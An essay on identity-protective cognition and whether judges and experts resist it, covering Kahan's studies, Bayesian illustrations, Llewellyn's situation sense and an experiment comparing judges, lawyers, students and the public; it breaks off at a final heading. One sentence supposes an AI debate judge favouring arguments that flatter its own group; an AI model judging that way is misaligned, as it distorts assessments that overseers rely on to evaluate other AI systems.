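# Do professional judges and domain experts resist identity-protective cognition?

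## What identity-protective cognition is and what resisting it would mean

Identity-protective cognition is a bias in how people weigh evidence and arguments. People who show it lean, usually without noticing, towards the conclusion that suits a group they identify with, such as a political party, a church, a profession or a set of friends with the same outlook. The bias is a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by any goal other than accuracy, such as keeping up a good opinion of oneself or excusing something one has already done. Much of the research is American, and a good deal of it comes from Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale. His account starts from a pattern in Americans' answers to factual questions such as whether people are heating the climate and whether concealed handguns raise the murder rate. The answers tend to go together, and a person's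 values predict them, even though each question depends on separate evidence.

Court judges, scientists and physicians also hold values and belong to groups. Whether their training makes them less prone to identity-protective cognition is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because two people can both reason well about the same evidence and still end up disagreeing more than they did before.

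Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes the motive behind identity-protective cognition as protecting one's standing in a group that shares one's values. Once a belief about some fact signals membership in the group, holding the opposite belief harms a person's standing, and people unconsciously adjust what they find credible to avoid that harm. The philosopher Flores (2025), in *Identity-protective reasoning*, objects that concern for one's standing also includes ordinary vanity about how one looks to others. She defines the motive more narrowly, as the wish to defend a social identity that comes with a particular view of the question. The difference is slight for most experiments, but it matters in studies of professionals because Flores counts professional roles as social identities.

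Flores also describes how people respond to an unwelcome finding. They examine it more closely than they would a welcome one, so they find flaws that they would have missed in the welcome one. They search their memory for facts that support their side, or they think of a rival explanation, such as attributing a warming trend to a natural cycle or to biased scientists. Each step may be competent, and the resulting belief does fit the evidence and hypotheses the person has assembled. This makes the bias hard for people to notice in themselves, and it makes a well-argued written justification, such as a court's opinion, weak evidence that its author was free of the bias.

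Kahan describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues told members of the public about scientists with impressive credentials. One was a meteorology professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the researchers asked subjects how strongly they agreed that he was an expert on global warming. Half the subjects read that he thought the risk was high and half that he thought it was low, with the same credentials in both versions. Subjects tended to accept his expertise when his view was the usual one among people who shared their outlook, and to doubt it when it was not.

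### The bias in terms of Bayes' rule

Kahan states the bias in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely a person thinks a hypothesis is before seeing the evidence, expressed as a ratio of for to against, so odds of 1:4 correspond to a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio, or weight of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A ratio of 1 favours neither side and leaves the odds unchanged. As Kahan points out, the formula doesn't specify where the likelihood ratio comes from. A person could take it from anywhere and still multiply correctly. For the procedure to lead towards the truth, the ratio has to come from things that bear on truth, such as the size of the sample or the soundness of the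 method, but in identity-protective cognition it comes from the position of the person's group.

In an invented example, several towns impose a night-time curfew on teenagers, and a study reports that burglary fell more in those towns than elsewhere. A fair reading gives this result a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the hypothesis that curfews reduce burglary. Ana starts at odds of 1:2 and Ben, who is far more sceptical, at 1:40. Both give the study its fair weight. Carla starts at 1:2, like Ana, but her friends and her party regard curfews as an insult to the young. She looks for faults in the choice of towns, finds a few, and gives the study a ratio of 1.

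| | Prior odds | Weight given to the study | Odds after one study | Odds after five such studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 : 2 (33%) | 4 | 2 : 1 (67%) | 512 : 1 (99.8%) |
| Ben | 1 : 40 (2%) | 4 | 1 : 10 (9%) | 25.6 : 1 (96%) |
| Carla | 1 : 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 : 2 (33%) | 1 : 2 (33%) |

Before the study, Ana and Ben both thought that curfews probably do nothing. Afterwards they are on opposite sides, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 31 points to about 58, although neither did anything wrong. (Ana's odds are still twenty times Ben's, as they were before the study.) A pollster who saw only this would report polarisation. Worse, anyone who used final opinions to identify the biased person would pick Ben, who is furthest from the study's conclusion, and miss Carla.

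The difference between Ben and Carla becomes clear as studies accumulate. After five independent studies of the same quality, Ana and Ben are both nearly sure that curfews work. Carla is still at 33%, and she will still be there after fifty. Kahan's worry about public debate is that people with opposing outlooks who reason like Carla will not converge, however much valid evidence they get, unless something changes what they stand to lose by holding the belief.

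Even a ratio of 1 would not by itself show that Carla was engaging in identity-protective cognition. Kahan gives a hypothetical example of six partisans and a climate change study that two of the Republicans already know. They weighed it fairly when they first read it, so their priors already include it and they are right to give it no further weight. An experimenter who gives everyone the same article and records whose views change will therefore mistake some people who already knew it for stubborn ones.

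### Confirmation bias and honest differences of value

Confirmation bias means giving evidence more weight because it fits what one already believes, whether or not a group identity is at stake. In Bayesian terms, the prior sets the likelihood ratio. In Kahan's example, a man convinced that human-caused climate change is not happening learns that the US National Academy of Sciences disagrees, and infers that the Academy has no expertise on the subject. Observers usually can't tell identity-protective cognition from confirmation bias, because a person's group tends to have shaped the prior as well.

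A researcher can distinguish identity-protective cognition from confirmation bias by changing the group's stake without changing people's prior beliefs. Kahan and several collaborators did this by telling people about geoengineering, a technological remedy for warming that would not require limits on commerce. Subjects with pro-market leanings, who tend to doubt climate change, then rated the evidence for climate change as much stronger. Subjects with anti-market leanings found that evidence less convincing than they did after reading about the need for stricter emission limits. Another way is to pick a topic on which people have no opinion yet. People who read about the risks of nanotechnology for the first time divided according to their groups' attitudes to technology in general, a split that confirmation bias gives no particular reason to expect.

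Identity-protective cognition is not always easy to distinguish from reliance on prior beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* that political identity is correlated with prior beliefs about the facts in many of these experiments, so what looks like loyalty may be the effect of those beliefs. Relying on prior beliefs is not always a fault. In an example from Flores, a friend reports having come back from the Moon yesterday, and the listener assumes it is a joke without wishing to defend anything.

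Ana and Ben might agree on every fact about curfews and still disagree about whether fewer burglaries justify keeping teenagers indoors. That is a value question, because the answer depends on what matters and how much, and no later observation can settle it. Neither of them is biased merely for weighing liberty and safety differently. But one of them would be showing bias by accepting an argument from liberty when it protects their own people and rejecting it when it protects someone else's. On a question of fact, an observer could, at least in principle, compare the weight a person gives the evidence with the correct likelihood ratio. Arguments about values have no such ratio, so this kind of inconsistency may be the only sign of bias an observer can detect.

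### Swapping the group and holding the rest still

An identity-swap experiment tests for identity-protective cognition by changing only which group a conclusion favours while holding the relevant facts and rules fixed. In Kahan's model case, participants watched a film of demonstrators accused of harassing passers-by. Some were told that the demonstrators were opponents of abortion outside a clinic, others that they were gay-rights advocates outside a recruitment centre. Viewers of opposing outlooks who had heard the same description disagreed about whether the demonstrators had blocked people or screamed in their faces. More tellingly, viewers who shared an outlook disagreed if they had heard different descriptions.

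The disagreement among like-minded viewers is the key evidence. An innocent divergence like Ana and Ben's cannot explain it, because everyone watched the same film, nobody had seen it before, and the experimenters decided which description each viewer heard.

An older and more famous experiment falls a little short of this. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment summaries of studies with the same methods and opposite results, and each side rated the study that supported its view as stronger. But the experimenters had asked subjects for their opinions immediately beforehand, and Kahan notes that subjects may have felt bound to stand by them. The experiment also sorted people by their prior opinion instead of their group, so confirmation bias could also explain the result.

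Because each person sees only one version, the swap can reveal differences between groups but cannot show that any particular viewer or court judge was biased. Viewers might also believe, rightly or wrongly, that one kind of protester is generally more aggressive than another. That belief, rather than a need to protect their own identity, could shape how they interpret an ambiguous shove. An experimenter can reduce this second problem by choosing a case in which the parties' identities have no bearing on the facts or the rule.

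People resist identity-protective cognition if they weigh evidence or interpret a rule the same way regardless of which group benefits. One measure is the identity effect, the number of percentage points by which a person is more likely to reach a conclusion when it favors their group than when it goes against it. If people with some outlook find a violation 65% of the time when the finding suits them and 40% of the time when it does not, the effect is 25 points. Full resistance would mean an effect of zero. A judge can score zero while holding strong political opinions, or while misreading the statute, provided the misreading is the same for everybody.

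### Measuring identity and sorting values

To run an experiment on identity-protective cognition, a researcher must know in advance which conclusions will threaten which people. Kahan's group mostly predicts this from cultural worldviews, meaning a person's position on two scales. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), an experiment that included sitting court judges, explains how the group measures these worldviews. The hierarchical-egalitarian scale measures whether a person thinks authority should follow fixed social roles. The individualist-communitarian scale measures whether a person thinks people should secure their own wellbeing, without collective help or interference, or share responsibility for everyone's.

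The usual short questionnaire about values has twelve items. The researchers cut it to four because they feared that judges would abandon a long one. Each item was answered on a six-point scale of agreement. Two were about whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights and whether a more equal distribution of wealth would improve society. The other two were about whether government sometimes needs to keep people from hurting themselves and whether it should "stop telling people how to live their lives".

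People's values go with their beliefs about facts. Kahan (2013) observes in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* that people who value equality and community tend to think concealed handguns increase crime, while people who value hierarchy and individualism tend to think gun control increases it. Each group has something to lose from evidence that supports the other's belief.

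Kahan treats party, religion, region and worldview as imperfect proxies for a disposition that nobody observes directly, and he thinks researchers should use whichever proves most useful. An economist's attachment to a school of thought, or a surgeon's to surgery, may have nothing to do with hierarchy or equality, in which case a worldview scale would miss it. A null result on such a scale therefore applies only to cultural identity, not to these professional attachments.

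Court cases raise a further difficulty because the law often requires judges to use values. Nobody can apply the phrase "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, a central American antitrust statute, without some view of the statute's purpose. Supreme Court Justice William Douglas thought its purpose was to keep economic power dispersed. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, thought it was to promote consumer welfare. Each view fit its holder's politics. Kahan and colleagues nonetheless treat both as intrinsic to law, meaning that the decision properly calls on such values, and judges argue for them openly. Extrinsic values are those that should have no bearing on the decision, and it would have been plainly illegitimate for Douglas or Bork to decide an antitrust case by the religion of the litigants or by which ruling would help a presidential candidate.

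The distinction narrows what counts as evidence of bias. Judges appointed by different parties may vote differently on antitrust because they hold different theories of the statute. A swap experiment avoids this ambiguity if the feature it changes is one the law treats as irrelevant. People can still dispute where to draw the line. For example, someone who thinks the consumer-welfare theory was always politics presented as law will find the category of intrinsic values too broad.

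### Why skill in reasoning may not help

Kahan claims that skill in deliberate reasoning can strengthen identity-protective cognition, because skilled reasoners are better at fending off unwelcome arguments and quicker to see what a piece of evidence means for their group. This runs against the expectation that careful, clever people would resist the bias, which fits the view of many psychologists that errors of judgment come from fast, intuitive thinking and that slow, deliberate thinking is the remedy.

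In the 2013 experiment, Kahan gave 1,750 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball; 13% worked out that the ball costs five cents. Some subjects then read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that sceptics do. Subjects rated the test as a better sign that someone is reflective and open-minded when they had read that their own side scored higher, and this effect was largest among those who had scored highest on it.

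Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) found something similar in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* when they asked subjects to interpret a set of figures. When the figures were presented as results from a trial of a skin-rash treatment, the most numerate subjects interpreted them much more accurately than the rest. When the same figures were presented as results from a study of a gun ban, subjects divided by politics, and the division grew with numeracy. Some researchers have since replicated this pattern, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) did not. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, they tested five contentious issues and found that more numerate Americans read the figures more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics. Overall, people still read the figures more accurately when the result suited their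 politics.

Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that reasoning this way is rational for the individual. One voter's belief about the climate has no effect on the climate, but a voter whose belief conflicts with their group's can lose the trust of people they depend on. When everyone reasons this way, citizens of a democracy struggle to agree on the best available evidence.

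Court judges are good at deliberate reasoning. A large sample of them averaged 1.23 correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with roughly 0.65 for the public. If Kahan is right about skill, this would not protect judges from identity-protective cognition and could make them more prone to it, so we cannot assume that expertise helps. But samples of the general public include too few scientists or court judges to show whether experts follow the public's pattern. Experts may also have something besides reasoning skill, such as the trained ability to recognize types of case that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called situation sense.

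### Whether resistance is worth having

Flores disputes the assumption that people should always resist identity-protective cognition. The available evidence is sometimes misleading, as it was when colleagues ridiculed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren for proposing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A community is therefore safer if some members hold out for unpopular views, and group loyalty can make them stubborn enough to do so. Flores argues that this loyalty can also serve individuals when the evidence about a marginalised group is skewed. Nineteenth-century doctors agreed that strenuous exercise was dangerous for women, who had little chance to show otherwise, and a woman who examined that consensus more harshly than a neutral person would have ended up nearer the truth. Flores's defence applies only if people use sound methods and give way when the case against them becomes strong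 enough, and the community benefits only if groups share their evidence. She does not extend the defence to dominant groups, whose interests the available evidence already favours. Her argument about communities relies on the value of having committed advocates on each side, so it seems to fit the advocates better than the person who must decide between them.

A court judge who decides by group loyalty denies the losing side a fair hearing, and a scientific adviser who does so distorts the evidence everyone else relies on. A debate judge, who decides which of two AI systems has won an argument, could fail in the same way by favoring an argument that makes the judge's group look good, whether or not it is sound.

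## Why professional training might protect

The main reason to think legal training might protect lawyers and judges from identity-protective cognition is situation sense. Llewellyn developed the idea to explain why lawyers agree with one another as often as they do.

### Llewellyn's puzzle

*Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (Llewellyn, 1950) argued that legal rules rarely force a single answer. One lawyer may read an earlier decision as binding only as far as its outcome strictly required, and so set aside most of what the court wrote. Another may read the same decision as laying down a general rule and extend that rule to new facts. Both readings are correct by the profession's standards. Llewellyn counted 26 different ways of handling earlier cases in one day's opinions from a good state court, and he thought all of them legitimate. Statutes leave as much room for interpretation.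 He listed the accepted principles for interpreting them in opposing pairs: a statute cannot go beyond its text, for example, but a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. He concluded that a disputed point of law has "two, three, or ten" correct answers.

With that much freedom, a judge could choose the answer that suited their own side and still write an impeccable opinion. Yet Llewellyn also thought lawyers could predict the outcomes of legal disputes remarkably well.

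Llewellyn thought that lawyers learn to see a dispute as an instance of a familiar type, which suggests a sensible solution. In one of his examples, a man who managed two estates stole from both, then used money from one to cover a payment due from the other. The estate whose money he had used sued the bank. Llewellyn thought that nobody could evaluate the appeal properly without understanding how banks work. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court sees the sense of the situation so clearly that sorting the precedents is almost automatic. According to Kahan and colleagues, he believed that lawyers still use formal argument to get other lawyers to recognise the same type of case.

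Llewellyn warned judges against responding to the particular litigants instead of the type of situation, because they might then mistake "accidental sympathy" for justice. Rohan (1963), in *The Common Law Tradition*, gives the example of a widow who sues a railway. A lawyer with situation sense would disregard that she is a widow.

### Expert judgment as trained perception

Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, offered a more general account of how experts think. In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), he argued that following a rule is fundamentally a form of pattern recognition. People rapidly and mostly unconsciously match what they encounter to examples stored in memory, as when they recognise a face.

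Medical diagnosis shows how this works. Suppose a patient has had a fever for weeks and has thin dark lines under the fingernails. An experienced physician notices the lines, connects them with the fever and suspects an infection of the heart valves. A novice might ignore the lines. The experienced physician then analyzes the case deliberately, ordering blood cultures and a heart scan and considering how likely each result would be with and without the infection. Without the initial suspicion, the physician would not have known to order those tests. The results and the patient's progress then show whether the suspicion was right. By thinking over such successes and failures, the physician gradually learns to notice the right things.

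Kahan and colleagues explain that, for Margolis, careful reasoning both corrects fast intuition and depends on it. Intuition gives reasoning the right material to work with, and it becomes reliable only because reasoning keeps correcting it. Margolis later used this account to explain disputes over environmental risk. Schlager's review of his *Dealing with Risk* gives the example of nuclear waste sites, which many citizens consider extremely dangerous but in which experts see little danger. On Margolis's theory, the citizens lack the stored examples that guide the experts.

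### How perception could keep group loyalty out

If Margolis is right, what people notice before they start to reason matters. Suppose a bylaw bans "vehicles" from a park, and the police fine the organisers of a rally for bringing in a generator on a trailer. A reader without legal training may first notice whether the organisers are gun owners or climate activists. If that reader is clever, they can then find a respectable argument for whichever result suits their side, because a trailer is a vehicle in some senses but not others.

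Lawyers have seen many disputes about the scope of a word in a statute, so they consider the purpose of the ban, whether the bylaw covers things that cannot move by themselves, and how courts have read similar bans. They do not consider the organisers' politics, so group loyalty has less influence on their judgment. Lawyers also get direct practice in disregarding identity. Kahan and colleagues mention an American rule of evidence that forbids lawyers to use a witness's religious beliefs to attack or support the witness's credibility.

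But group loyalty could also affect what a lawyer recognises in a case. The same lawyer might see a public safety case when opponents hold the rally and a free assembly case when friends do, and then analyse either one flawlessly. Margolis's account doesn't rule this out.

Rohan found a related gap in Llewellyn's theory, which gives court judges no method for separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In a case about a defective car wheel, the manufacturer Buick had bought 80,000 wheels from the same supplier without finding defective wood in any of them. Llewellyn treated this fact as one that merely attracts sympathy to one side, but Rohan thought it was plainly relevant. Rohan also observed that Llewellyn drew most of his examples from commercial law. People's political identities are seldom at stake in disputes about banking, so these examples are weak evidence about whether situation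 sense would be reliable in a case about abortion or immigration.

### Four hypotheses

Kahan and colleagues set out four hypotheses about how legal training affects identity-protective cognition.

*Universal vulnerability* is the hypothesis that training makes no difference, so court judges are as prone to the bias as anyone else. *General immunity* is the hypothesis that legal training protects people whatever they are reasoning about. Finding this would have astonished Kahan and colleagues, given Kahan's earlier findings about skilled reasoners. *Domain-specific immunity*, which follows from Llewellyn and Margolis, is the hypothesis that training protects lawyers and court judges when they reason about law, because it has taught them to recognise patterns there, but not when they think about the climate or drugs. *Acquired neutrality* is the hypothesis that the protection comes from the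 habit of deciding cases impartially, which court judges have and practising lawyers do not. The habit might protect court judges everywhere or only in legal work.

The table shows where each hypothesis predicts that a group will display the bias.

| Hypothesis | Laypeople | Law students | Lawyers | Court judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal vulnerability | Legal and other tasks | Legal and other tasks | Legal and other tasks | Legal and other tasks |
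| General immunity | Legal and other tasks | Legal and other tasks, but perhaps less than laypeople | Neither | Neither |
| Domain-specific immunity | Legal and other tasks | Other tasks, and perhaps to a lesser degree legal tasks | Other tasks only | Other tasks only |
| Acquired neutrality | Legal and other tasks | Legal and other tasks | Legal and other tasks | Neither, or other tasks only |

To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to give the same people both legal and non-legal tasks, and test lawyers as well as judges. Law students are also useful because their situation sense is only partly formed. When Kahan and colleagues ran such an experiment, the results fitted domain-specific immunity best.

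Under the hypothesis of domain-specific immunity, court judges may still disagree in legal tasks, but not because of which group a ruling favours. Llewellyn himself thought that they differ in temperament, with some enjoying innovation and others preferring order and caution. A cautious temperament might well be more common among those with a hierarchical worldview, in which case hierarchical and egalitarian court judges would rule differently even without group loyalty. An identity-swap experiment can separate temperament from group loyalty, because a cautious court judge should be equally cautious in both versions of the case.

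Kahan also conjectured, in remarks reproduced on Josh Blackman's blog in *So — is expert decisionmaking subject to cultural cognition?* (2011), that experts err in their own field when something interferes with their professional habits and they fall back, without noticing, on the habits of laypeople. This is plausible, but the theory that training protects experts would be impossible to refute if its defenders could explain any biased ruling afterwards as a lapse. They need to specify in advance what would cause a lapse.

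### Does legal work train good intuitions?

Margolis's account depends on experience correcting an expert's perception, which does not always happen. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions only under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

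Nurses who care for critically ill newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. When researchers asked about specific incidents, the nurses identified a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who pick stocks do not meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict its future price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

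Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the experienced professionals who perform poorly. But a court judge's work includes several quite different tasks, and Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have real expertise in only some of what they do. That fits the idea of domain-specific immunity, though it suggests that the domains may be much narrower than "law". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking the sums that customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This casts doubt on an example from Kahan and colleagues, who cite accountants searching records for fraud as a case of trained pattern recognition.

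A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial is making a forecast, but if the defendant stays in jail, the judge never learns whether they would have come back for the trial. Interpreting statutes offers better conditions for learning. Legislatures reuse familiar phrases and courts follow precedent, so the cues are fairly regular. Teachers correct law students, lawyers lose arguments, and appeal courts reverse trial judges. This feedback is slow, and many rulings never reach an appeal court, but a lawyer receives a good deal of it over a career.

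However, this feedback mostly teaches lawyers how other lawyers will read a text. A reversal on appeal shows only that more senior judges disagreed, whereas a baby's blood test gives the same result whatever the nurses believe. Value questions have no equivalent of the blood test. Legal work therefore seems well suited to teaching people to agree with their profession, but it is less clear that it teaches them to be right in any further sense, or that it would correct a bias shared by the people giving the feedback.

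Court judges cannot settle the matter by examining their own minds either. Richard Posner, a prominent American judge, has written that judges' cultural commitments influence how they assess factual claims. Kahan and colleagues discount this testimony, arguing that people cannot reliably detect unconscious bias in themselves. By the same reasoning, judges' confidence in their own neutrality is weak evidence that they are neutral. Kahneman and Klein likewise conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

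### Could the consensus be a shared bias?

Lawyers might agree with one another because they share a prejudice. Kahneman and Klein accept agreement among peers as a sign of expertise only if there is also evidence that the consensus reflects objective success. Firefighters who believe that one captain is better than another can point to how far the fires spread, but lawyers have no obvious comparable measure.

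Kahan's description of expertise makes this worry harder to dismiss. In his remarks on Josh Blackman's blog, he called it a kind of "professional cultural cognition", in which experts use cues from their profession to decide what is true and whom to trust, much as laypeople do with cues from their own communities. In a blog reply, *Experts and Cultural Cognition*, Fourcultures suggested that cultural bias may already have influenced who counts as an expert, and that experts tell their audiences and sponsors what they expect to hear.

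The same suspicion applies to one of Llewellyn's examples. Around the end of the nineteenth century, American courts generally applied precedent rigidly, yet they expanded it boldly to issue injunctions in labour disputes. Llewellyn thought this was because they saw an urgent need. A striking worker could reasonably have objected that the courts saw the situation as employers did.

Defenders of the theory can answer that court judges do not all share a worldview. Loyalty to opposing cultural groups should make them disagree, so it cannot easily explain why they agree. Judges of every outlook might still agree because they dislike the same kind of defendant, but in an identity-swap experiment, that dislike would produce different results in the two versions of the case. If judges with opposing worldviews reach the same result in both versions, neither group loyalty nor a shared prejudice against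 one of the parties is a likely explanation.

Defenders can also argue that professional agreement means more in law than in medicine. Physicians could all be wrong about what causes ulcers, because the cause does not depend on what they think. But the correct reading of a statute depends at least partly on which ways of reading statutes lawyers and judges accept. I find this a persuasive defence of the claim that lawyers apply the law evenly, but it does not show that the law they apply is fair.

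Comparing conservative and liberal lawyers would not reveal a bias they may share in favour of lawyers, because both groups have the same interest in protecting their profession's reputation and income. Researchers could look for this bias by varying the profession of a person in the case. For example, the person accused of overcharging an elderly client could be a lawyer in one version and an accountant in the other.

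## The experiment comparing judges, lawyers, law students and the public

Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether legal training protects people from identity-protective cognition. They recruited 1,554 Americans: members of the public, law students, practising lawyers and sitting judges. All participants imagined that they were judges and ruled on two invented disputes over the wording of a statute. The disputes included a detail meant to stir group loyalty without changing the law. Participants next rated eight risks to society, such as global warming, and then answered the four questions that measured their cultural worldview.

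### Who took part

The polling firm YouGov recruited 800 members of the public to match the national population. Their average age was 52, and the median participant had some college education. All 253 judges sat in state courts, about half in trial courts and half in appeal courts. Roughly 200 responded to invitations at judicial conferences, and the rest came from two online continuing education lectures for judges. The lawyers practised in six states and Washington, D.C. The law students attended Harvard, Yale, Temple or William & Mary and had finished at least one semester.

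Kahan and colleagues report 217 lawyers and 284 students in the article's abstract, but 225 and 250 in its main text. Only the abstract's numbers add up to 1,554. The discrepancy is too small to matter much for the results.

A more serious concern is that the judges were volunteers, and the article does not report what share of those invited agreed to take part. Judges who resent questions about their values may have declined. The invitation also said that the study concerned legal reasoning in the public, law students, lawyers and judges. A judge who read this and then saw a case about a border fence might well have suspected a test of bias and taken extra care. The researchers reduced this risk by asking about values at the end and showing each person only one version of each case.

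### Water in the desert and a leak from a police file

In the first case, the US government is suing people who left 400 ten-gallon plastic water containers along fifty miles of desert in a wildlife reserve on the Mexican border. A statute forbids "depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" there, and each container could cost the defendants $500. They argue that they left the containers temporarily, for use and reuse, and did not throw them away. The government replies that the defendants "deposited" the containers by leaving them unattended, and that "junk" and "debris" cover any man-made object foreign to the habitat.

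Half the participants read that the defendants belonged to an immigrants' aid group, which expected that migrants at risk of dying from dehydration would find the water. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who meant to drink the water themselves over three months while they built a fence to keep illegal immigrants out.

In the second case, a police officer appeals his criminal conviction. His sister owned a family-planning centre, and he told her that a job applicant there belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate, which he had learned from a confidential police file. Under the statute, an official who "knowingly violates" a ban on disclosing such information commits a crime. The officer admitted knowing that the disclosure broke his department's policy, but said he did not know the statute existed.

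The appeal therefore depends on what "knowingly" covers. If it covers only the facts, namely that he was disclosing information, that it was confidential and that it concerned a private citizen, the conviction stands. If it also covers the existence of the legal ban, his ignorance is a defence and he gets a new trial. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar wording. In 1971 it held that a defendant did not need to know about the regulation he had broken, and in 1985 that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew the law did not authorise what he did with food stamps. In one version of the case, the sister's centre gave out free information about birth control and abortion, and the applicant opposed abortion. In the other, it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives to abortion, and the applicant supported abortion rights.

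The two worldview scales combine into four outlooks, and Kahan and colleagues expected each case to divide a different pair. The water-container case would divide hierarchical individualists from egalitarian communitarians, who disagree about how dangerous illegal immigration is and how readily to excuse it. A ruling against the aid workers would please the first group and offend the second, and a ruling against the fence builders would do the opposite. The leak case would divide hierarchical communitarians, who tend to oppose abortion, from egalitarian individualists, who tend to see abortion rights as a sign of women's equal standing.

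The researchers, a group of lawyers and one Ohio trial judge, considered these details irrelevant to the legal questions. That seems right for the leak but less certain for the water containers. The fence builders would come back to drink from their containers, while the aid workers left theirs for strangers, and a careful reader could think that leaving them for strangers is closer to abandoning them.

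### How each group ruled on the water containers

The table shows how often people found that the defendants had broken the law. Its last column gives the identity effect in percentage points.

| | Violation by aid workers | Violation by fence builders | Identity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualists | 77% | 41% | 77 − 41 = 36 |
| Public, egalitarian communitarians | 52% | 74% | 74 − 52 = 22 |
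| Students, hierarchical individualists | 63% | 36% | 63 − 36 = 27 |
| Students, egalitarian communitarians | 43% | 32% | 32 − 43 = −11 |
| Lawyers, hierarchical individualists | 40% | 33% | 40 − 33 = 7 |
| Lawyers, egalitarian communitarians | 33% | 25% | 25 − 33 = −8 |

For the public, the average of 36 and 22 is 29 points. Averaging the two outlooks removes the influence of any reason they share for treating the aid workers more harshly. For example, if everyone thought that leaving containers for strangers looked a little more like littering, both outlooks' figures for the aid workers would rise by the same number of points. This would raise the effect for hierarchical individualists and lower it for egalitarian communitarians by the same amount, so the average would stay at 29.

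The lawyers' results show why this is useful. Lawyers of both outlooks were 7 or 8 points more likely to find a violation by the aid workers than by the fence builders. If that difference is not due to chance, something about the case caused it rather than loyalty to opposing groups. The average effect is close to zero. Judges of both outlooks were also slightly less likely to find a violation by the fence builders. Hierarchical individualists were a little harsher than egalitarian communitarians in both versions, which would fit a difference in temperament, but the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

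Averaging cannot remove the effect of a reason that people with one outlook give more weight than people with the other. Egalitarian communitarians among the public may have excused the aid workers because the water could save lives and they thought this should count. Some of the public's 29 points could then reflect a moral view about mercy instead of loyalty to a side. If so, part of what lawyers have learned is that such considerations don't bear on the meaning of "debris".

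### The leak, and the problem of near-unanimity

The leak divided the public less. Egalitarian individualists upheld the conviction 52% of the time when the officer had helped the pro-choice centre and 60% when he had helped the pro-life one. Hierarchical communitarians upheld it 53% and 39% of the time, respectively. The differences are 8 and 14 points, an average of 11.

Between 82% and 95% of lawyers upheld the conviction, depending on their outlook and the version they read. Rates this high leave little room for an identity effect to appear. Among egalitarian individualist lawyers, 88% upheld the conviction even when that outcome went against their side, so the version that suited them could raise that rate by at most 12 points, and it raised it by 7. Among hierarchical communitarian lawyers, the difference between versions was one point.

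Kahan and colleagues regard the agreement between lawyers and judges as a finding in itself. The public split almost evenly over the same statute, so its wording alone does not settle the answer. The researchers conclude that lawyers and judges saw something in the case that laypeople did not, an ability they call situation sense. They also note that their hypothesis would hold even if lawyers disagreed, as long as the disagreement did not follow worldview.

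Both replies are reasonable, but the leak case is still a weak test of whether lawyers resist political loyalty. If nearly every lawyer thinks a question has one answer, their responses are little guide to what lawyers do when their training lets them defend either side, which is when political loyalty would be most able to affect their answers. The water-container case is a better test, because between a quarter and two-fifths of the lawyers found a violation. The more informative half of the evidence on lawyers therefore comes from a single case.

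### The size of the effects

The researchers also estimated the effects with a statistical model that uses each person's exact position on the two worldview scales. The estimates are for someone moderately committed to an outlook, meaning one standard deviation from the average on each scale. This is probably why the model's estimate for the public on the leak is 16 points, compared with 11 from the raw percentages. The table shows the model's estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

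| | Water containers | Leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

A negative number means that people leaned slightly against their own side. None of the hypotheses predicts this for judges, and zero is well within the interval, so chance is the most likely explanation.

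The best-supported result is that judges and lawyers were less prone to the bias than the public on these two cases. The public's average effect was 27 points larger than the judges' (±14) and 20 points larger than the lawyers' (±16). Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

About three-quarters of Americans think that politics influences state judges' rulings to a moderate or great extent. If laypeople read a statute according to which side benefits, they will see bias in rulings against their side even when the judge was impartial. Kahan and colleagues call this the law's "neutrality communication problem". In their view, legal training teaches judges to be neutral but not how to show their neutrality to people without that training. Public trust or distrust is therefore weak evidence of whether judges are biased.

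### How strongly the results favour no effect in judges

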